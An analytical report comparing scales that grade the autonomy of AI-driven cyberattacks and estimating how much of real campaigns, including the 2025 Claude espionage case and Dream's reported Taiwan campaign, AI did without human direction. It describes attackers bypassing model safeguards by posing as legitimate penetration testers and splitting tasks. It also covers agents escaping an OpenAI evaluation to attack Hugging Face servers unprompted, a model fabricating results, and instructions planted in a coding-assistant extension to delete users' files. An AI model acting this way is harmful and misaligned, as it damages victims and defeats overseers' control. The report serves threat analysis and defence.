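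The CAI paper credits CAI with full automation of all four phases in a table, but elsewhere calls fully autonomous security systems premature and concludes that effective operations still require "human teleoperation". In a June article, Mayoral-Vilches described CAI as his team's work "towards" Level 4 and as "semi-autonomous" in practice, the term he uses for Level 3 in the article's Table 2. He places both XBOW and CAI, the products he discusses most, at "Levels 3-4", so neither has a single grade on the scale.

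Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with the best human performer on each of 54 hacking exercises and found it 11 times faster overall. Some of the runs they counted included human intervention, so the figure partly reflects people and CAI working together. The results also varied widely by type of exercise. CAI took nine minutes on reverse engineering (figuring out what a program does from its compiled code), while the humans took more than four days. It was slower than the humans at exploiting flaws in compiled programs, taking about 28 hours to their 21.5. A "yes" under "exploit" therefore covers both easy tasks and those where CAI was slower than people.

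The October 2025 guide keeps the table but redefines the levels around supervision. Level 0 now means work with conventional tools and no AI, which is a sensible repair. Level 1 covers basic help such as filtering alerts, Level 2 covers specific tasks done under supervision, Level 3 covers whole workflows within set limits, and Level 4 leaves strategy and exceptions to people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give automated vulnerability scanning as an example of Level 2, but their table has "no" under scanning at that level. A scanner is Level 2 according to the text but has no row of its own in the table.

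### Grading by who has to approve

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, leave phases out of the level altogether. Their survey, which they have updated since its first release in October 2025, covers 274 papers on AI agents and security. It sorts systems by how much they do without human approval:

- Level 0 only makes recommendations.
- Level 1 is a copilot that assists a human operator.
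- Level 2 carries out parts of a workflow alone but needs approval at critical points.
- Level 3 plans and executes a task from start to finish with little or no human intervention.

A level describes the authority designers gave a system, regardless of what its underlying model can do. Two systems can run on the same model, one at Level 1 and the other at Level 3, and differ only in whether a person has to approve each action.

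Graded this way, offensive and defensive systems look very different.

| Level | Offensive systems (47) | Defensive systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 39 | 5 |

Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences in acceptable risk. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a server can halt a company's work, so its designers keep a person in charge. Offensive research agents often run in isolated test environments, called sandboxes, where a mistake does little harm. Their high autonomy levels are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker would risk leaving unattended on a real network, where a mistake can alert the victim.

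The survey also reports that 85.7 per cent of defensive systems keep some form of human approval, against 17 per cent of offensive ones. This restates the result on autonomy levels, because Shahriar and colleagues counted every system below Level 3 as having an approval step. At least one grade is also doubtful. Their example of a rare Level 3 defensive system is a paper that they describe elsewhere as a study of failures in *assisted* threat-intelligence work, which sounds more like Level 1. They also left dual-use systems out of the comparison, so it covers only the 47 clearly offensive and 35 clearly defensive systems.

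"Start to finish" at Level 3 refers to the task a system was built for, which is usually much shorter than an attack. In a separate count of attack stages, the survey found 52 papers on discovering vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them. Only 13 dealt with what follows a break-in, three with taking data out and two with keeping access. An agent that only finds bugs and one that breaks into a network and steals its data can both be Level 3 if they work by themselves. Reading the level together with the stages covered would distinguish them, much as a driving automation level has to be read with the system's operational design domain.

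### The same systems on both scales

The table lists grades for four systems on both scales, and the two sets of grades have little in common. Where neither paper assigns a grade, the one listed comes from applying the scale's own rule.

| System | What people do | Mayoral-Vilches (0–5) | Shahriar and colleagues (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Carry out every action | 2 | 1, by the rule |
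| VulnBot, automatic mode | Set the target | 3 | 3 |
| Incalmo | Set the goal | 3, by the rule | 3 |
| CAI | Set the task, may interrupt | 4 | 2 or 3, by the rule |

PentestGPT is an adviser under both rules, but Shahriar and colleagues cite it as an example of the trend towards fully autonomous execution. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes PentestGPT as relying heavily on human intervention, which agrees with Mayoral-Vilches.

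VulnBot is at level 3 on both scales, which is the top level of one and two levels below the top of the other. It assigns reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation each to specialised agents. A planner orders the tasks, and a summariser passes results between the agents. Users can run it in automatic, semi-automatic or human-involved mode, so under the survey's rule the same program could be placed at two or more levels. Kong and colleagues tested only the automatic mode, because human involvement was too subjective and variable to quantify.

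In that mode, VulnBot completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing exercises, and 69 per cent of the subtasks. GPT-4o completed 21.2 per cent of the tasks. With a component that looks up reference material, VulnBot also carried out complete attacks on some practice machines where GPT-4o had needed human help. A system can therefore have the top grade for authority and still fail more than two tasks in three. The failure rate would matter more than the grade to a hacker deciding whether to run VulnBot unattended.

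Incalmo, the toolkit that let language models complete multistage attacks in Anthropic's tests, gets the same grades as VulnBot on both scales. The grades don't reflect that Incalmo helps a model move through a network and steal data, while VulnBot's exploitation phase ends with control of a target machine. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, CAI ranks above both because it deals with fixes. Under the survey's rule, CAI ties with them if its operators only watch, and ranks below them if its operators have to approve important steps.

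### A level for each kind of action

An alternative to giving a whole system one level is to rate its actions separately. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, called for a taxonomy of autonomy levels like those in other industries and asked whether one system might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. The Security Autonomy Matrix, a guide for security teams published in August 2026, takes up this idea. The SANS post that introduces it argues that levels should be assigned by kind of action, because an agent's actions differ in how much harm a mistake could cause.

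The matrix has a row for each security workflow in which an AI could make a costly mistake, such as removing phishing messages from staff mailboxes. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and when to reconsider. There are five levels of autonomy. At L0 a person does everything, and at L1 the AI only advises. At L2 it acts only after a person approves each action. At L3 it acts within set limits and passes exceptions to a person, and at L4 it acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

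Leaders set these levels separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. A mailbox agent might read at L4 and delete at L2, since people can't always recover messages it deletes by mistake.

Grading each class of action separately would largely resolve the dispute over XBOW. It searched for and checked flaws at roughly L4, but reported them to companies at L2 because staff reviewed each report. "Requires no human input" is therefore roughly true of finding flaws but false of reporting them. Mayoral-Vilches and XBOW were using the same word to describe different classes of action.

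The classes can also describe the theft from the retailer, although the matrix wasn't designed for attacks.

| Class | A defender's agent | The gang's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searches logs and mailboxes | Maps the network, copies customer records |
| Write | Isolates a computer, disables an account | Installs a backdoor |
| Send | Emails a member of staff | Sends the ransom demand |
| Spend | Uses cloud computing quota | Rents servers |
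| Delete | Purges mail, removes a firewall rule | Erases its traces, encrypts files |

The risks change when the user is an attacker. For a defender, reading is usually the safest class because a wrong read alters nothing, although broad access can expose sensitive data. In an attack on the retailer, reading the customers' data is itself the theft. Letting the agent read freely while a person approves everything else would be a cautious setting for a security team, but it would let a gang take the whole database. Anyone adapting the matrix to measure hazard would have to weigh each class by its harm to the victim.

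Like the survey's levels, the matrix records what an agent is permitted to do, and someone accountable has to fill it in. A gang has no reason to keep such a record, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which approvals a future user will require. For judging hazard, it is more useful to know what an agent would do without the approval step, which a VulnBot user can remove just by changing modes.

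## Scales that grade real attacks and malware

Investigators of a real break-in can see which steps the software took and sometimes where a person stepped in, so they don't have to guess which settings the attacker chose. Two companies that track hackers have built numbered scales on this kind of evidence. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence (information about attackers and their tools), grades individual malware programs and campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the part of Google that follows hacking groups, numbers the stages of attackers' use of AI in general. Both scales describe what attackers did, so a capable model that nobody has misused yet has no grade.

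### Recorded Future's five levels

Recorded Future's *AI Malware* presents the AI Malware Maturity Model, or AIM3. A maturity model ranks how far an organisation has adopted a practice, from first trials to routine use. Defenders already had such models for their own use of AI, but Recorded Future found none for attackers. It also wanted to counter hype about AI malware. Between July and November 2025, four reports claimed some kind of "first-ever" AI malware, and other researchers criticised many of the claims as academic, experimental or underwhelming.

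The company defines AI malware as malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI, either in its development or while it runs. A program qualifies if a language model wrote its core, even if the program never contacts a model when it runs.

| Level | Name | What attackers do with AI | Recorded Future's placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experimenting | Build prototypes and demonstrations | MalTerminal, PROMPTFLUX, PromptLock |
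| 2 | Adopting | Support familiar work, such as phishing emails and coding | FRUITSHELL, Amazon Q extension, OSSTUN |
| 3 | Optimizing | Call a model during the attack to generate commands or adapt code | Lamehug, HexStrike-AI, Villager, QUIETVAULT |
| 4 | Transforming | Run AI frameworks that plan several steps and use tools, with a person in the loop | The spying campaign Anthropic detected in 2025 |
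| 5 | Scaling | Run whole campaigns with no human oversight | None |

All the entries are single programs except the campaign at Level 4, which Anthropic made public in November 2025. Recorded Future calls this placement contested and has verified no activity at Level 5.

### Adoption at the bottom, oversight at the top

Levels 1 to 3 rank how seriously attackers have adopted AI. Only Levels 4 and 5 consider the human role, with a person in the loop at Level 4 and nobody overseeing the attack at Level 5. Programs that work in much the same way can therefore be two levels apart.

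PromptLock is ransomware that uses a language model while it runs to read the files on the victim's computer and write a ransom note to suit them. That matches the description of Level 3, where attackers use a model to inspect their surroundings and generate commands almost in real time. Recorded Future nevertheless puts PromptLock at Level 1, because soon after its discovery it turned out to be a prototype for an academic paper. If a gang used the same code against a hospital, the grade would have to rise.

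Recorded Future places Lamehug at Level 3 and PROMPTFLUX at Level 1. Lamehug steals information. It uses an online service from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to ask a language model for commands that survey the victim's machine. PROMPTFLUX asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code, then runs the new version to stay on the computer. In November 2025, Google listed both as the first malware it had seen that uses a language model while running, calling Lamehug PROMPTSTEAL. Google labelled PROMPTFLUX experimental, whereas Ukraine's computer emergency team found Lamehug and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28.

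Separating malware in real use from experimental malware would help a security team decide which threat to block first. Lamehug has a known state user, while PROMPTFLUX was still an experiment. The distinction is of little use for grading autonomy, because PROMPTFLUX is the more autonomous of the two. It alters itself without asking anyone, whereas Lamehug only fetches commands.

Success also affects the grade. Someone planted instructions in an extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling the AI to delete the user's files and cloud systems. Errors in the code stopped it from working, which Recorded Future cites in placing it at Level 2. QUIETVAULT, which used AI to steal credentials from software developers, reached Level 3 because it worked. FRUITSHELL, a script for controlling a computer remotely, is at Level 2, although its only connection with AI is some fixed text meant to mislead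 security software that uses language models.

A tool's level can also depend on who developed it. OSSTUN, a tool for controlling compromised machines, is at Level 2 because a state-sponsored group developed it with Gemini's help. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another group, linked to China, that used Gemini to design an automated framework for penetration testing. Google disabled the group's assets while it was still trying to build the framework. That work could be Level 1, as a prototype, or Level 2, as a real attacker using AI to write code, and AIM3 has no rule for choosing between them.

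The line between Levels 3 and 4 is no clearer. Villager is a penetration-testing framework that connects a language model to conventional hacking tools. Recorded Future defines Level 4 by "AI-native" frameworks and calls Villager AI-native, but rates it Level 3 because it calls a model and uses agents. HexStrike-AI is also rated Level 3. The spying campaign may have been rated Level 4 because it had real victims, but the definition of Level 4 doesn't require any. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that attackers now have HexStrike-AI, so its rating would need to be reconsidered.

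### What kept the spying campaign off Level 5

Recorded Future graded the campaign Level 4 because it still needed 10 per cent human intervention at some decision points, the smallest human share consistent with Anthropic's estimate. How Anthropic counted the work is a separate problem, but the size of the share does not affect the grade. Level 5 allows no human oversight, so a campaign in which people made one decision in a thousand would also be Level 4.

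The definition of Level 5 requires that there be no human oversight, but the reason given for the placement is that there was no human intervention. An attack that someone watches but never has to correct meets the intervention criterion but not the oversight one. The two wordings of the HACCA definition differ in the same way.

Level 5 also requires automated decisions "at scale" in planning, execution and persistence (keeping access to a network after the first break-in). An AI that robbed one retailer entirely on its own and then left would meet the condition about people but not the one about scale.

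AIM3's five levels don't account for whether malware carries its own model, which directly affects human control. Recorded Future also sorts AI malware into five types, and one of them, "LLM-Embedded", carries its own model onto the victim's machine. The company has seen no confirmed example. Lamehug depends on an outside service whose provider could cut it off. Malware with its own model would keep working after the model's provider, and perhaps the malware's owner, had lost contact with it.

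Recorded Future has a commercial interest in AIM3, and its article ends by offering to help customers track malware along the scale. This doesn't seem to have inflated the grades, since most are low and the article argues against alarm. But it may have influenced the choice to grade malware families, because a graded list of them is a convenient product for a company that sells information about malware.

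### Google's Stage 5

Google's scale is part of its AI Threat Tracker, a quarterly report based on its tracking of hackers, the defence of its own services and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. The mid-November 2026 edition includes a chart that Help Net Security captions "LLM maturity timeline". The Korean outlet OhmyNews and a Greek report, enikos.gr's *Google* (2026), both say the threat has now reached Stage 5, in which AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Neither defines any other stage.

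Stage 5 on Google's scale most closely matches Level 4 on AIM3, because AIM3's Level 5 excludes people. Google expects operations to "move further along the autonomous scale, approaching fully agentic intrusions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. It expects sophisticated attacks of that kind within three to six months.

Google's publicity piece *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* blurs this distinction. It describes attackers' software that scans updates, works out which flaw each one fixed and builds an attack, "all without human involvement". That phrase applies to a few steps of an operation, while Stage 5 covers more of the operation and includes a person.

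"At least one human operator" sets a minimum but no maximum, so the stage covers attacks with very different amounts of human work. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked spying group, Vapor Panda, had used an open-source framework called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The operator picked the targets and gave the agent written instructions at decision points. Against a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent an old copy of the mail server's directory, and the agent used keys in it to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes.

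Kaspersky, another security company, investigated intrusions at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day on reconnaissance and were then inactive for two weeks. Then they installed an agent built on CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. The agent secured its access and surveyed the machine within two minutes, and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to move between machines, steal passwords and export a database.

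Both campaigns meet the reported definition of Stage 5, although in one of them people did the whole break-in. Both would also score 4 on AIM3, since the models planned and used tools with a person in the loop. Neither scale distinguishes an operator who types an occasional instruction from one who does an entire phase.

The 2025 spying campaign also fits the wording of Stage 5, since AI did most of the work across several phases and people made the main decisions. The timeline reaches Stage 5 only in November 2026, so that date may mark something else, such as when several groups began working this way or when Google saw them do it. If so, the stages describe periods and are less suited to grading single attacks, which is what an assessor would want to do.

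### exploit_agent

The most autonomous case in Google's November report involves flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. A security update protects only those who install it, and attackers can compare the code before and after the update to find what was wrong. Doing this by hand takes time and skill.

Google found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server where an attacker kept tools and stolen data. The framework's several AI agents, connected to both commercial and locally run models, compared the code of popular web applications before and after each update, looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and data about the victims pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation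 of flaws without a person in the loop.

The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) goes beyond the evidence, since the automation Google described runs only from reading an update to launching an exploit. The server also held scripts for later phases, including mapping internal networks, guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that let an intruder run commands on a web server. But scripts follow fixed steps, and the news reports do not show that the agents decided when to use them. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google's threat group, made a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She described the first case her group had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in.

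Google's use of "first" depends on which phases it counts. Two months earlier, in a September report, it said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. But the same report, as summarised by Help Net Security, described a criminal whose agents harvested passwords and other credentials from across the internet in under six hours. The agents ran the scanning, fixed their own errors and switched internet addresses without manual intervention. The later case added exploit writing for newly fixed flaws.

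On AIM3, exploit_agent doesn't fit any level exactly. The nearest is Level 4, which covers the coordinated agents, but its definition includes a person in the loop, and exploit_agent stands out for running without one. Level 5 removes the person but requires an end-to-end campaign. Level 3 fits the use of a model to write code during an attack but leaves out the coordinated agents. Level 1 seems to describe trials, and the server held data stolen from victims, so the operator was attacking real targets even though the configuration file calls exploit_agent a "pilot".

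The grade exploit_agent gets on Google's scale depends on what counts as a phase. Infosecurity Magazine's list of the phases that frameworks like ARTEX cover begins with reconnaissance and scanning, followed by initial access. Writing and running an exploit both fall under initial access on that list, so exploit_agent might cover only one phase, or two if searching for targets counts. MITRE's ATT&CK puts developing an exploit and using it to get in under separate tactics, which makes two phases even without the search. If two phases are enough for "several", exploit_agent is at Stage 5, since a person set it up and provided its access to the models.

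Google's definition would then put exploit_agent at the same level as Vapor Panda's campaign. The ARTEX agents did much more of each attack than exploit_agent, but they had an operator who intervened, while nobody approved exploit_agent's steps. A single number can't show both how much of an attack the agents carried out and how much a human was involved.

### The campaign that Dream described

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported research by Dream, an Israeli AI and cyber-defence company, on a four-day campaign in early July. Dream described it as the first observed end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the evidence was an online archive of 1,395 files. The files showed that the attackers had built their platform from two freely available agent systems, Hermes and OpenClaw, neither made for hacking.

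The platform mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then expanded to a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and government suppliers. Up to eight agents worked at once, and they ranked the possible routes in. If a route failed, the platform sent another agent to search the internet for alternatives. Dream couldn't identify the underlying model, but it found that the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the job as an authorised penetration test.

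Dream did not name the victim and said only that it had warned a country in the Asia-Pacific region, but a person with knowledge of the incident told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry refused to comment. It also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who accepts that the agents ran the intrusion from start to finish but says they "invented nothing new". The agents found login systems that didn't check digital signatures, data services open to anyone, and passwords built from employee numbers.

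The account comes from one vendor, Dream, which benefits from alarm about such attacks. Its chief strategy officer said that every government should take attacks like this as its basic assumption. Still, a large archive of the attackers' own files is better evidence than a guess from network traffic. The claim that the attack was autonomous is weaker. Dream's researchers found internal communications between the operators, in Simplified Chinese, so people were involved in some capacity. Somebody also chose a government to attack, gave the model its cover story, and perhaps decided to move on to the energy companies. Both grades depend on how often the operators intervened during the four days, which the press accounts don't report.

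If the agents ran alone once they had their target, the campaign is the best candidate so far for AIM3's Level 5, although whether it ran "at scale" is arguable. If the operators made decisions along the way, it belongs at Level 4, like the 2025 spying campaign. On Google's scale, those decisions would place it at Stage 5. Without them, it would be closer to the "fully agentic intrusions" that Google still expected in November, three months after the Dream report came out. Google may not have accepted Dream's description, or it may have had a more sophisticated kind of attack in mind.

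### Where the two scales disagree

Recorded Future itself assigned the table's AIM3 grade for the 2025 campaign. The other grades are based on each scale's wording as published or reported.

| Case | AIM3 | Google's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 spying campaign | 4 | 5 |
| Vapor Panda with ARTEX | 4 | 5 |
| exploit_agent | No exact fit, nearest 4 | 5, if its steps count as several phases |
| Dream's campaign, operators made decisions | 4 | 5 |
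| Dream's campaign, agents ran alone | 5, if it counts as "at scale" | Beyond the definition of 5 |

The scales differ only in numbering for the two campaigns at the top. AI doing most of an attack under some human control is a 4 on one scale and a 5 on the other. Dream's campaign is similar. Without the operators, it would move past the ordinary case on both scales, and both would describe the same change.

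exploit_agent exposes a real difference between the rules. AIM3's Level 5 demands two things at once, a complete campaign and no people, so a system that meets only the second has nowhere to go. Google's Stage 5 counts phases and is satisfied by any human presence, so it can accommodate exploit_agent but gives no credit for the missing approvals. AIM3 could fix its problem by grading coverage and human direction separately.

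An attack that nobody ordered is hard to place on either scale. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve their tasks. Nobody had told them to attack it. OhmyNews, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, says they ran code on 41 production servers. They went from controlling one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI did have some oversight, since a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning in the test environment on 27 June and staff had decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

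One of the best-documented attacks without human direction falls outside both scales. AIM3 describes what "threat actors" build, and OpenAI was not trying to attack anyone. Google's Stage 5 requires a human operator, and this attack had none in the usual sense. Leaving out such attacks is reasonable for companies whose customers want to know what criminals and spies are doing, but it is a serious gap for a developer or lawmaker who wants to know what AI systems do when nobody directs them.

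### What investigators can see

Google says that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving recognisable traffic and traces in their code. It expects espionage groups that value secrecy to use them selectively, because the tools are noisy and models sometimes invent details. Google found exploit_agent on a server its owner had left exposed, and Dream found its archive online. Careful attackers are less likely to make such mistakes, so the highest grade given on either scale is a minimum for what attackers have achieved, if the vendor has described the human role correctly.

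The human role is often the hardest part to reconstruct. CrowdStrike could tell when a person had stepped in because it recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's operator typed instructions to the agents. An archive of an agent's files may contain every command the software ran but none of the decisions its owners made over the phone.

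## Counting the share of an operation done without human direction

To calculate the share of an operation done without human direction, an assessor has to choose a unit of measurement, such as a command, a decision, a working hour or a phase, decide where the operation begins and ends, and set a rule for what counts as human direction. Any of these choices can change the result a great deal. An assessor who has every command from an attack but no record of the phone calls between the people running it will probably get a higher share than one who has both, because the calls may reveal human direction that the commands don't.

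### One theft, three percentages

Suppose the gang that robbed the retailer had used an AI agent and kept complete records. The theft took 1,000 commands, 20 decisions and 40 working hours, counting both the people's hours and the agent's.

| Unit | Whole theft | People | AI agent | Autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| Decision | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Working hour | 40 | 6 | 34 | 85% |

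All three percentages are correct. The agent's share of commands is higher than its share of decisions because, when a person decides which server to attack, the agent still runs the commands.

Commands are the easiest unit to count, because computers log them, but also the easiest to inflate. Suppose an agent has issued 950 of an operation's 1,000 commands, a share of 95 per cent. If it then gets stuck and repeats a useless scan 1,000 times, its share rises to 97.5 per cent, and it looks more autonomous because it performed worse.

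Counting decisions avoids this, but computers don't log decisions as such, so an assessor has to read the transcript and judge which steps involved a real choice. If humans made four decisions, an assessor who counts 20 in total would put the AI's share at 80 per cent, while one who counts 200, by including choices such as which folder to open first, would put it at 98 per cent.

Agent hours and human hours are hard to compare because an agent may finish in a minute what takes a person all morning, and several copies can work at once. If the agent's 34 hours replaced 340 hours of skilled human work, it did 340 of 346 hours' worth, which is also 98 per cent. A single approval affects the share much more when counting phases, because phases are few and large. If the theft had eight phases and the four human decisions fell in four different ones, the agent completed only half the phases alone.

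None of these figures measures the longest stretch that the agent worked without a person. If people take the fourth, eighth, twelfth and sixteenth of 20 decisions, the agent never takes more than four in a row, and the gang has to keep someone available until the sixteenth. If people take the first four instead, the agent takes the remaining 16 by itself and nobody has to stay available. The autonomy share is 80 per cent in both cases.

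If humans intervene *k* times at even intervals, the longest stretch between interventions is about 1/(*k* + 1) of the operation, however high the share of decisions made without human direction. For example, if nine of 1,000 decisions are evenly spaced human approvals, the share is 99.1 per cent and the longest stretch is about a tenth of the operation.

In the breach of Mexican government agencies, which MITRE has added to ATT&CK, an AI agent ran most of the commands, but a person prompted it often. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* reports a count by the research firm Gambit Security, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran about 75 per cent of the commands sent to government computers. TechRadar gives the same figure. The lone hacker typed 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about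 five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. Some prompts may have done little more than tell the agent to continue, but an agent that gets a prompt after about every five commands is still under close human direction. The remaining quarter of the commands wasn't necessarily run by a human either, because the hacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

### Four kinds of human involvement

People can set an attack's goal, approve its steps, check its results and correct its mistakes. This involvement counts as human direction only if the operation can't continue without it, which isn't always easy to tell.

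Suppose the gang's four decisions were of different kinds: choosing the retailer, approving the exploit, checking that the stolen passwords worked, and correcting the agent when it mistook a test database for the real one. An assessor who doesn't count one of these as human direction should also remove it from the total number of decisions, because the agent didn't make that decision either.

| Human decisions that count | AI's part | Autonomy share |
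|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| All except the choice of victim | 16 of 19 | 84% |
| The approval and the correction | 16 of 18 | 89% |
| The correction only | 16 of 17 | 94% |

Target selection comes before the operation, so strictly speaking the operation doesn't need it to continue. Leaving it out matches how SAE treats the choice of destination, but an assessor then has to report target selection separately.

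A check counts as direction if the next step waits for it. A gang member who reads the agent's progress notes while it keeps working is only supervising. According to Irregular, the checking in the 2025 espionage campaign went beyond supervision, because people had to return to check whether credentials worked and whether findings were worth pursuing. This slowed the campaign, and Irregular considers it one of the practical barriers to fully hands-off attacks.

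Approvals are harder to classify. The agent may need one because its judgement is poor, or its owner may insist on one out of caution, and the pause looks the same in a log. Testers on a cyber range can tell the two apart by removing the approval and checking whether the attack still succeeds, but investigators can't rerun a real attack. If the approval was only a precaution, the autonomy share understates what the agent could have done alone.

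### Where the 80 to 90 per cent comes from

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known autonomy share for a real attack, an estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of "all tactical work independently". Anthropic's threat intelligence team based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. The company published no itemised count of tasks, so the figure is an inference from traffic.

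The accounts also differ on what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic released a shorter web announcement under the same title, and Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress in December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Account | Claude's 80–90% is a share of |
|---|---|
| Full report | Tactical work |
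| Web announcement | The campaign |
| Graham, speaking | Work that previously required humans |
| Graham, in writing | Campaign tasks |

Claude's share of the tactical work differs from its share of the whole campaign, because tactical work excludes strategy, such as choosing targets, which people did. If strategy made up a tenth of the campaign and Claude did 85 per cent of the tactical work, Claude's share of the campaign would be 76.5 per cent. The full report also puts the human part at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", the same share that the tactical estimate leaves to people. Both estimates can be right only if strategy took almost no effort.

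Measuring "work that previously required humans" means comparing the attack with a hypothetical one by a human team. Graham's written statement gives a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. If the operator counts as an eleventh person, Claude's share is ten elevenths, or 91 per cent, just above the top of the range.

Anthropic also published timings for two sequences in the campaign. In one, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, and used it to get in. Claude's part took 1 to 4 hours and the operator's took 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted accounts, created a backdoor user and sorted the data by intelligence value. That took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. With these details, the share of work done without human direction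 can be recalculated in several ways.

| Unit | Published facts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the two sequences | Claude 3–10 hours, people 7–30 minutes | 95–96% |
| Equivalent staff | Ten people's work, one operator | 91% |
| Phases that Claude mostly performed | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Phases with no human approval | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The hours row pairs Claude's shortest times with the operators' shortest, and Claude's longest with the operators' longest. Pairing Claude's shortest time, three hours, with the operators' longest, 30 minutes, still gives Claude 86 per cent of the total. In the last row, only reconnaissance and writing up the results count as Claude's work, because people chose the targets at the start and had to approve steps in the other three phases.

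The hours row does not match the headline figure. If people did 10 per cent of the work alongside ten hours of Claude's, they would have spent 67 minutes, more than twice the maximum in the published sequences. One likely explanation is the time they spent checking Claude's results. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to validate all its claimed results carefully. That would be hard to do in two to ten minutes, so either the timings leave out most of the validation or it was less careful than Anthropic supposed.

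The average may also not apply to the successful break-ins. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a handful. An attempt that failed early would have consisted mostly of reconnaissance, which Claude did almost alone. If the 80 to 90 per cent figure covers all the attempts, the human share could have been higher in those that succeeded. Anthropic gives no separate figure for them.

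### Where people stepped in

The operators began by entering a target. To persuade Claude to take part, they posed as staff of legitimate security firms and broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic describes three later points at which people gave approval: before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, before using stolen credentials to move through a network, and when deciding what data to take and keep.

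The web announcement puts the number of human decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If these were 10 to 20 per cent of all decisions, a campaign would contain between 20 and 60. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, or whether it counted decisions at all.

"Campaign" is ambiguous here too. The full report describes operators starting campaigns by entering a target, which suggests one campaign per target. With about 30 targets, that could mean as many as 180 human decisions, though attempts that failed early would have needed fewer. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the training organisation SANS, instead reports that people intervened four to six times "during the entire campaign" against all the targets. It also repeats a claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected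 the day after the announcement to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

The attackers' working hours are some of the best evidence of human direction. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham's statement also mentions lunch breaks. These breaks suggest that the operation depended on people and that Claude's unattended stretches usually fitted within a working day, as the published runs of one to six hours would have. But the attackers may simply have preferred to be present, so their hours can't show whether they had to be.

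The same doubt applies to the approvals. According to Klein, Claude listed what it had found and didn't start testing for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the list. Graham's written statement describes the models as requesting approval, and concludes that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. The evidence offered for that requirement is mainly that people were asked for approval. If the attackers chose to build in the pauses, a bolder group could remove them. But if the pauses were there because Claude's fabricated credentials would otherwise have ruined the next step, removing them would only have made the attack fail sooner.

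Klein said that building the attack framework was the hardest part and took the most human labour. The framework tracked each attack, moved it from phase to phase and passed results between sessions. Whether the labour of building it belongs in the count depends on where the operation starts. If the gang in the invented example had spent 60 hours building its agent's harness, counting those hours would reduce the agent's share of working hours from 85 per cent to 34 per cent. If the gang reused the harness on 30 retailers, two of those hours would count towards each theft, and the share would be 81 per cent.

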